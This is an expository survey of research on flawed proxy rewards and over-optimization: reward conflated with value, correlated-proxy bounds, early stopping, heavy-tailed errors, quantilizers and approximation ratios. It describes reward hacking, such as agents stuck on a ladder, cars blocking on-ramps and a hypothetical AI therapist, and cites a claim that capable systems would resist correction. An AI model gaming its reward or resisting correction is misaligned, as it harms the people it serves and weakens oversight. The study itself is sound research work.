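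With an efficient robot, the designer should choose the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. In the ranking example these are revenue and engagement at first, and optimizing them raises true utility for a while. The designer has to change the proxy or stop the robot before the ordering changes, which happens when all four attributes reach 5. The robot must also move slowly enough for people to keep up, and must not interfere with their control. If the two remedies are combined, so that each new proxy contains the most and least valuable attributes at the margin and the robot leaves everything else unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state.

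Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the designer would have to know the true utility function to find the attributes that matter most at the margin, and could then just give that function to the robot. The same reviewer doubted that holding omitted attributes constant is desirable, since a robot whose proxy doesn't mention a tree's height would have to keep cutting the tree as it grows. Both objections are serious for anyone hoping to use the remedies directly, but neither applies to the theorem about omitted attributes.

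### Mistaking a means for an end

A proxy can be complete and still lead to very bad results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which the proxy's only fault is that it rewards a step on the way to the goal. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability p of taking it to a middle state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is M. From the goal, it always returns to the common state. The middle state is worth visiting only because it leads to the goal.

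The agent's task is to maximize its long-run average reward per step. Take M = 100 and p = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal, so it earns 99 every 102 steps:

$$\frac{p(M-1)}{1+2p} = \frac{0.01 \times 99}{1.02} \approx 0.97$$

No policy does better. The worst policy is to reach the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

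Now suppose that the proxy is right about the common state and the goal but gives the middle state 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the middle state and stay | −1 | 5 |

An agent that optimizes this proxy stays in the middle state forever, which is the worst policy available. The proxy assigns its highest value to the goal, 20 times that of the middle state, but going there means a long wait in the common state afterwards, and the agent can collect 5 at every step by staying put.

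This is consistent with the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the loss from a uniform error of ε. That bound is for discounted totals, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a bound of 2ε per step. The uniform error here is 6, so the bound is 12 per step. The best policy averages 0.97 per step and the worst −1, so no policy can lose more than 1.97, and the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

A smaller error, just over 1.99, would have caused the same loss, because the agent prefers to stay whenever the proxy reward of the middle state is above 0.99. The proxy never underestimates anything in this example, which removes the factor of 2 from the bound and leaves a maximum loss of about 1.99. The actual loss is 1.97, so the theorem's bound is almost exact here, and the two results differ only in which errors are called small.

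An error of 2 is 2% of the reward at the goal but slightly more than the whole range of average rewards that the agent can achieve. The agent can receive the goal's reward of 100 on only one step in 102, while it can collect the error at every step. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the achievable range, the bound requires a uniform error below about 0.1, or a thousandth of the reward at the goal. With M = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the best average is still about 1 and an error of 2 is still enough to produce the worst policy, but 2 is now only 0.2% of the largest reward. This percentage can be made arbitrarily small, so no fixed percentage of the largest reward is a safe error in every environment of this kind.

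### How reward learning produces this error

People might easily introduce the error in the middle state. A state's value, in the technical sense, is how well an agent can expect to do from there onwards if it acts optimally. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the middle state has a value of about 97, because the agent is one step away from collecting 100, and the goal has a value of about 99. Reward and value therefore differ greatly for the middle state and very little for the other two.

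Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and zero point, it is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the optimal policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and p is small enough. With M = 100 and p = 0.01, a β of 2.1% is sufficient.

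Ordinary reward learning can push β to 1. When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual method applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward within each clip. But people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, and an assistant that misses this will keep cooking vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

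Suppose each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting state, and people judge each step by its immediate reward plus the value of the state where it ends. The immediate rewards are the same in both clips, so the choices depend only on the values of the two end states. The learning method then treats these differences in value as differences in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant. In the example, the proxy rewards would be 0, 97 and 99, and the agent would again stay in the middle state. With p = 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01, which is barely more than the M needed to make a trip to the goal worthwhile. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the same failure.

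The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not help. This is a problem for Grace's expectation that learned values will approach the intended ones as training data grows. More data reduces errors that come from having too few examples, but not an error that comes from misunderstanding what people's choices mean.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the therapist earns reward each time a patient resists,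 and cured patients stop coming, the best policy under the proxy may be to keep asking for one-minute efforts forever. A company would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if its most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. They have proved this only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The therapist example is hypothetical, and one stuck game character is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

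Rewarding progress is not always harmful either. A method that Andrew Ng and two co-authors published in 1999 adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. It rewards the change in estimated value from one state to the next, so in the three-state example an agent would receive a bonus of 97 for entering the middle state, nothing for staying there, and a penalty of 99 for returning from the goal to the common state. The bonuses and penalty cancel over a full round trip. Penalizing each action by how much worse it is than the best available action is also harmless. Staying in the middle state would then carry a penalty of 1.97 per step, and moving on would carry none. But Marklund and colleagues report that in 2024 tests by W. Bradley Knox and others, agents that maximized learned approximations of this second reward did poorly in several environments.

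## The view that tolerable error depends on how hard the proxy is optimized

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ranking example, the proxy ignored two of the four things the designers cared about. Optimizing the proxy first raised true utility from 16 to 20, then lowered it to about 14, although the error in the proxy stayed the same. People who take a third view of flawed objectives generalize from cases like this. They think judging whether an error is tolerable requires knowing how far the system will depart from ordinary behaviour to raise its score. If they are right, developers can make up for a mediocre proxy by limiting how hard the system optimizes it.

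The theorems behind this view use different measures of error and optimization pressure. The choice of measure matters because a policy can be almost identical to the reference policy by one measure and very different by another.

### Correlated proxies

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind. Someone who wants shorter commutes might reward a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of all traffic, since in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report that simulated cars optimizing this proxy blocked the on-ramps of a highway, so that traffic already on it moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so ordinary driving had not shown that average speed could rise without shortening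 commutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by its correlation ρ with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This is a kind of average error, and the two rewards can still differ by any amount on states and actions the reference policy never visits. Developers can estimate ρ by having people score a sample of ordinary behaviour.

For pressure, they use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between occupancy measures. If μ is the occupancy measure of a policy, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, then

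$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}$$

The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence as a policy shifts towards behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, the χ² divergence is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9.

Let G be the policy's gain in average true reward over the reference policy, counted in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. Let Ĝ be the gain in proxy reward, counted in the same way. The theorem is that

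$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

provided that the policy does nothing the reference policy never does.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them Z (true) and Ẑ (proxy). The difference E = Ẑ − ρZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ², or 1 − ρ². Under the new policy, E averages Ĝ − ρG. That average can come only from the change in occupancies, so

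$$\hat G-\rho G=\sum_{s,a}\left(\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,E\right)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\right)\le\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Solving for G gives the theorem.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and a language model is answering a single prompt, so the occupancies are the probabilities of the answers. Suppose also that the reference model's proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the new policy draws at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the reference model's answers. The χ² divergence of the new policy from the reference model is then 1/q − 1.

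| Answers kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Top fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Top twentieth | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

The proxy is equally good in every row. Being more selective helps at first, but the guarantee starts to worsen somewhere between the top 20% and the top 10%, if not earlier. Below about the top 4%, the new policy is no longer guaranteed to beat the old one.

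The last column comes from a formula in Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They ask which true reward, out of all those with correlation ρ, would be worst for a given policy. Any such reward is ρ times the proxy plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, and the worst remainder is lowest where the new policy has increased its visits most. This gives

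$$G \;\ge\; \rho\,\hat G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat G^2}$$

Liu and colleagues train policies to maximize this quantity, and in their experiments these policies have better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw's method. But both formulas turn negative when Ĝ² falls below (1 − ρ²)χ², so the older bound was already as good as possible for deciding whether a policy is certain to improve on the reference policy.

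Both are pessimistic. If the true reward and the proxy followed a joint normal distribution, the true gain would be 0.9 times the proxy gain in every row, or 2.40 for the top hundredth, where the worst case is −1.78. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1, there are environments where some policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The theorem always compares policies with the reference policy, so it limits regret only if one already knows that the reference policy is close to the best.

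The theorem also depends on comparing occupancies. The usual penalty in RLHF compares action probabilities, which is equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but not for a policy that acts over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but its patients' blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

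### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures error differently, as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It treats both as directions in the space of occupancy measures, after removing the parts of each reward that no change of policy can affect. The angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A walled field can represent the space of policies. The proxy rises fastest to the north, and the true reward rises fastest 30° east of north. An optimizer moves north, and each metre raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.87 (the cosine of 30°). When it reaches a wall that runs 70° west of north, it can get further north only by following the wall. Each metre along the wall raises the proxy by 0.34 but lowers the true reward by 0.17, because the wall runs 100° away from the direction in which the true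 reward rises fastest.

Suppose developers know only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction raises every reward within that range if φ + θ is less than 90°, and lowers at least one of them if the sum is more. The proxy rises along the step at cos φ times its maximum rate, so the safe steps are those on which it rises at more than sin θ times that maximum. With θ = 30°, developers should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. With θ = 10°, they can continue until the rate falls below 17% of the maximum. Along a path of steepest ascent, the rate never increases again after falling, so one check at each turn is enough.

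In the field, the rule stops the optimizer at the wall, because 0.34 is less than 0.5. But the true reward might equally have pointed 30° west of north, in which case following the wall would have raised it by 0.77 per metre. The optimizer would still have stopped, because the proxy is the same in both cases.

The paper reports 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, using randomly generated rewards and proxies at various angles from them. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. That figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

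The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, and the guarantee fails if the true angle is larger. This limit is harder to obtain than a correlation because the angle gives weight to all states and actions, including many that no sensible policy visits. Two rewards can therefore agree on everything people normally do and still have a large angle between them. In an online discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one of the researchers accepted this and said that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate.

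### Heavy-tailed errors

Language model developers mostly rely on a KL penalty, and whether it protects them depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns have heavy tails, so a single day can outweigh years of ordinary trading, while people's heights have light tails, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

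*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It proves that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The reference policy then gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A policy that gives such answers once in a hundred tries, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average proxy reward by about 15. Its KL divergence is about 0.15, less than half that of a policy that gives one of two answers 90% of the time when the reference policy gives each half the time. If the policy instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 tries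 is enough to raise the average by the same 15, and the divergence falls to 0.0003.

The trick fails when the error has a light tail. For example, if the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), the same two policies would each gain about 10 and have a KL divergence of about 10.

The heavy-tailed policies behave like the reference policy on at least 99% of tries, and the rest of their score is error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has a light tail, its average returns to the starting level as the divergence goes to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it means that the true reward fails to improve, which need not be a disaster. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They expect that under an ordinary penalty the divergence and the proxy reward would probably both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too.

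The χ² divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that produces errors above 1,000 once in a hundred tries. A limit on χ² would exclude that policy, while any practical limit on KL divergence would allow it. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. A cap is harmless if differences beyond it don't matter, but a trading system with capped rewards gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

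Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem if they are also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty, provided that reward has no upper bound. Suppose, for example, that the true reward V and the error X are independent and follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 10 then has, on average, a true reward of 5 and an error of 5. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward, however hard the proxy is optimized.

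Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example with light tails in which it matters. V follows a standard bell curve. The error is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it follows a bell curve with a variance of 4, so mediocre answers receive noisy scores and all others receive correct ones. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V. Yet nearly all extremely high scores belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors, because such errors are more common than truly excellent answers. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average true reward at 0. It should be 1, because among mediocre answers the better ones need less luck. Either way, it stops rising.)

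Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When V and X follow a joint bell curve with mean 0, and one keeps only outcomes with a proxy score above some high threshold u, they find that

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>u] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}\;u$$

If the true reward has a larger variance than the error, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, and the true reward keeps rising with the threshold. For example, if the true reward has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1.5, the true reward rises by 0.69 for each extra point of proxy. But the correlation between proxy and true reward among the outcomes above the threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. A proxy may therefore still be worth optimizing even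 when it no longer distinguishes well between the best outcomes.

The condition on the variances matters. If the error instead has variance 4 and the true reward variance 1, with a covariance of −1.5, the fraction becomes −0.25. Each extra point of proxy then lowers true reward by a quarter of a point, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. Errors cause this kind of harm when they are large and tend to be higher for worse outcomes.

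In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error is heavy-tailed and is largest where the true reward is smallest. The true reward is never negative and averages 1 before optimization. Among outcomes with a proxy score above 100, the average true reward falls to about one ten-thousandth if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and to about one hundred-millionth if the chance is 1/x⁴. The lighter tail does more damage here because, in this construction, an error of a given size comes with an even smaller true reward when the tail is lighter. Judging the damage therefore requires some knowledge of which outcomes have large errors, as well as of how heavy the tail is.

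### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which limits optimization pressure without requiring an estimate of correlations, angles or tails. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score, takes the top fraction q of a reference distribution, and picks at random from within it. The reference distribution might be how likely a person would be to take each action. At q = 1 the agent then imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the person might conceivably take. The policies in the table of correlated proxies, which drew from the top fraction of a model's answers, were quantilizers.

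The guarantee takes one line to prove. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, never negative, and D and Q are the reference distribution and the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If people following their usual habits would cause a market crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. The same argument applies to the worry that a cautious agent might build a reckless one to do its work. If people would almost never build such an agent, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q is at most 1/q times as likely as they are to build one.

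This is an approximation guarantee in much the same sense as the greedy algorithm's 63%. It is a worst-case ratio, and it can be proved without specifying the hidden cost it bounds. However, Taylor's ratio compares the agent's cost with that of ordinary behaviour, whereas the greedy algorithm's compares its solution with the best one. A quantilizer may therefore be safe by this standard and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

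The ratio also shows how the tolerable error depends on optimization pressure. If k is the expected hidden cost under the reference distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. Suppose a trading system's proxy is profit, and ordinary trading earns 10 with a hidden cost of 0.1. The top tenth of trades earn 20 on average, the top hundredth 25 and the top thousandth 28. The guaranteed values are then 9.9 for imitation, 19 for the top tenth, 15 for the top hundredth and −72 for the top thousandth. If the hidden cost were 0.001, the top thousandth would have the best guarantee.

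*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy does better than the quantilizer on the same assumptions. If a strategy makes some action 1/q times as likely as the reference distribution does, the whole hidden cost might lie on that action, and the strategy's expected cost would then be k/q. Any strategy that raises no action's probability by more than this factor has the same worst case or a milder one. Among those strategies, the quantilizer has the highest proxy score because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as the limit permits. Such a limit would rule out the policies that defeated the KL penalty, including the one that made errors above 1,000 ten million times as likely.

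The quantilizer's guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that hidden effects are costs. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if an action can also have hidden benefits of unlimited size. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, so the reference distribution looks harmless, yet a quantilizer may pick entirely from the bad half. Without an upper limit on hidden benefits, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, never from anything in between.

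MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that their results depend crucially on the choice of reference distribution. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. The agent has to rank whole plans and pick once to keep the original guarantee.

Carey also tested the idea on three video-game tasks with flawed rewards, by training systems to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. These quantilizers beat agents that optimized the flawed reward in all three tasks. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation at Hopper, where a one-legged figure has to move forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in a driving task and in Video Pinball. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball.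 The systems there learned from 380 recorded games and only approximated the distribution in the theorem, so the result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of building a quantilizer than about the theorem. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter has also called training quantilizers an open problem.

### What a limit on pressure costs

An obvious objection to all these methods is that people want powerful AI systems to produce results that ordinary behaviour doesn't. Suppose that one in a billion of the research plans people write would lead to a cure for some disease. To have an even chance of finding such a plan, a quantilizer has to make those plans half a billion times as likely, and its guarantee then allows hidden harm to grow by the same factor. A limit strict enough to keep that harm low would also make the quantilizer very unlikely to find the cure.

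The same complaint applies to early stopping. A reader of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* imagined an agent that plays a Mario game and earns points for moving right. Early in training, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit, so the proxy agrees with a reward for falling into pits. If training had to be safe under every reward of that kind, it would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. Another reader replied that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The reply is correct, but someone then has to justify the limit.

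In practice, the amount of usefulness lost by limiting optimization varies a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues compared policies trained with their χ² penalty with policies trained directly on the true reward, which they knew because the tasks were simulated. The table shows average true reward in each task's own units.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, χ² penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
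| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

In traffic control and diabetes care, the limited policies achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, they achieved about 11%. These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't select it that way. Unlimited optimization of the proxy did far worse than the reference policy in all three tasks, so the limit didn't sacrifice any improvement that unlimited optimization would have achieved.

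Developers can also take steps that justify optimizing harder. In Laidlaw's theorem, a policy is certain to improve on the reference policy if Ĝ² exceeds (1 − ρ²)χ². Raising the correlation ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts 1 − ρ² from 0.19 to 0.02, which allows nearly ten times the divergence χ² for the same proxy gain Ĝ. The early-stopping paper suggests alternating between optimization and data collection, so that developers learn more about the true reward each time the rule stops optimization. A variant of Taylor's proposal, for agents that need to be cautious only in some respects, restricts their impact in a chosen domain and leaves them freer elsewhere.

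A better reference policy also helps. If one in ten of a model's plans is good, q = 0.1 is enough, and harm rises at most tenfold. But the guarantee only limits harm relative to the reference policy, and if an earlier round of optimization produced that policy, its hidden harm may already have grown. Ten rounds of picking from the top tenth allow the same ten-billionfold increase as ten steps in a row.

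Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for limiting optimization even if this requires a large sacrifice. Finding the point at which optimization becomes harmful requires knowing how the proxy's errors are distributed, which in turn requires knowing the true goal, and nobody can write that goal down. They regard harmful over-optimization as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

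Their default goes beyond the theorems they cite, which cover particular families of distributions and include cases where optimization stays beneficial however strong it is. Not knowing where the turning point lies also doesn't by itself justify stopping short of it, since one may stop too early as easily as too late. Their conclusion depends on the further claim that a sufficiently capable system would resist correction, so going too far could not be undone. For a traffic controller that engineers can retrain the next morning, it may be easier to watch the true results and back off when they start to fall.

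## Is a ratio the right measure of success?

Developers who stop optimizing early accept some loss of true reward, so they need a way to specify how much loss is acceptable. Classical approximation guarantees take the form "at least 90% of the best achievable", but such a percentage may be meaningless when the quantity measures how good an outcome is.

### Where the zero lies

Suppose the best outcome is worth 100 and an AI system brings about one worth 99. The ratio is 0.99. Now subtract 98 from both values. The values become 2 and 1, so the ratio falls to 0.5, although the outcomes and the gap between them haven't changed.

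Nobody would do this to the number of households the city's clinics serve, because serving none is a natural zero, which utilities usually lack. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, a utility function represents choices between gambles. Adding a constant to it, or multiplying it by a positive number, gives another function that represents the same choices. Temperature scales behave the same way. 20°C is twice 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

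The thermostat with a return of 7 out of a possible 10 had a ratio of 0.7. If its designers give it 9 extra points at every step, whatever it does, then with γ = 0.9 every policy's return rises by 90. The ratio becomes 97/100, or 0.97, although the room is no more comfortable. Distortion, the ratio from voting theory, needs a fixed zero for the same reason.

### Covers and independent sets

A ratio can mislead even when the quantity being measured has a natural zero, because one can often count either what a solution gains or what it loses. A vertex cover of a network is a set of points that includes at least one end of every connection. An independent set is a set of points with no connections between them. Removing a cover leaves an independent set, so the smallest cover leaves the largest independent set. A host who wants no feuding guests at a party can look for the fewest people to leave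 out or the most to invite, and the best guest list is the same either way.

A simple algorithm finds a cover with at most twice as many points as necessary. It picks a connection with neither end in the cover, adds both ends, and repeats until the cover touches every connection. Any cover must include at least one end of each connection the algorithm picked, and these connections share no ends, so even the smallest cover has at least half as many points as the algorithm's.

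Now suppose that 100 people form 50 feuding pairs. The host could leave out one person from each pair and have 50 guests. The algorithm leaves out both, so there are no guests. This still meets the algorithm's guarantee, because 100 exclusions is only twice the minimum of 50. Demange and Paschos (1999), in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, use these two problems, minimizing exclusions and maximizing attendance, to argue for a different measure of success.

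The guarantee of 2 may also require no skill. If a network's points can all be split into connected pairs, the smallest cover contains at least half of the points, so taking every point is within a factor of 2. Ausiello and Paschos (2005) point out in *Differential approximation* that almost any network allows such a pairing, so the worst possible cover usually meets the standard.

The same choice between measuring gains and measuring losses arises for AI systems. Suppose a system allocates treatment among 1,000 patients and the best allocation would save 990. If the system is guaranteed to save at least 90% as many patients as the best allocation, it could save only 891, and 109 people would die instead of 10. If the guarantee is instead that deaths will be at most 1.1 times the minimum possible, no more than 11 would die.

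### Regret and the range of outcomes

Regret does not depend on where zero is on the reward scale. The thermostat's regret is 3 with or without the bonus. But doubling every reward doubles the regret to 6, so the number is informative only if one knows what a unit of reward is worth.

Dividing regret by the range between the best and worst returns removes this dependence too:

$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{J^*-J(\pi)}{J^*-J_{\min}}$$

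The thermostat's worst possible return is 0, so its normalized regret is 3/10. With the bonus, the best return is 100 and the worst is 90, and the normalized regret is still 3/10. Ausiello and Paschos use the differential ratio, which is one minus the normalized regret, so it is 1 for the best solution and 0 for the worst. The algorithm for the party has a differential ratio of 0 whether the host counts exclusions or guests.

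Shifting and rescaling can turn 99 and 100 into 1 and 2, or into any other pair in the same order. A measure that is unaffected by these changes and uses only a solution's value and the best value must therefore give every solution short of the best the same score. To distinguish between those solutions and remain unaffected, a measure needs a third reference point.

Normalized regret also suits theorems about flawed rewards. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions and proves that worst-case regret, as a share of the range of true returns, is low if and only if the distance is small. The result covers any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return, even if the new policy is far from optimal for the proxy. Adding a constant bonus to the reward leaves these distances unchanged but can shift a plain ratio to almost any value, so the distances could not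 provide a similar bound on the ratio.

However, a terrible worst case can make a poor result look good. In graph colouring, the aim is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that connected points differ. The worst solution gives every point its own colour. Ausiello and Paschos report a fast algorithm with a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. In a network of 1,000 points that needs only three colours, this ratio allows the algorithm to use almost 200, which scores well mainly because the worst solution uses 1,000.

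The worst outcomes of powerful AI could distort the score far more. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill give an illustrative moral view on which the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. On that view, extinction has a normalized regret of about 0.01%, so a guarantee of 99.9% of the range between worst and best would permit it.

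### A fraction of the best possible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that most futures fall far short of the best also needs a zero point, which they set at extinction without a morally valuable successor. They give a value of 1 to a best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future has value p if it is as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Fixing these two values gives "half as good as the best" a definite meaning that doesn't change if the original scale is shifted or rescaled.

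It also makes their conclusion harder to accept. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. Anyone who values this at less than half of the best feasible future must think that a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better. (They need not think that anyone would be right to flip the coin.)

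Both ends of the scale are open to question. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, a reader pointed out that a violent extinction would be worse than zero and a happy decline over a billion years much better. The reply conceded that the definition should have specified near-term extinction. The same reader asked whether much of the possible value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures, in which case the scale would extend far beyond 1. The scale also extends below 0. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the essay's model of value, which multiplies factors between 0 and 1, for leaving out futures worse than extinction.

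A more serious difficulty is that the fraction depends heavily on whether value has an upper limit. Suppose an AI with slightly wrong values controls 1,000 units of resources. It uses 10 in the best possible way and wastes the rest on things that are neither good nor bad. If value is unbounded and proportional to the resources used well, the result is worth 1% of the best future. If instead x units used well are worth 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1, the same result is worth more than 99.99% of the best future.

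Bounded views also differ in how they treat harm. Some subtract the harms from the goods and apply the bounded function to the result, while others apply the function to each separately and then subtract. The table shows the resulting fraction of the best future.

| Use of resources | Unbounded | Bounded, harms subtracted first | Bounded, harms counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units good, none harmful | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
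| 10 units good, 1 harmful | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10 units good, 9 harmful | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Whether this AI's values are close enough therefore depends as much on the moral theory as on the size of the error. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on an unbounded view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference if the universe contains many other civilizations, because humanity then adds only a small part of the total, and over such a small range value rises nearly in proportion to what humanity adds.

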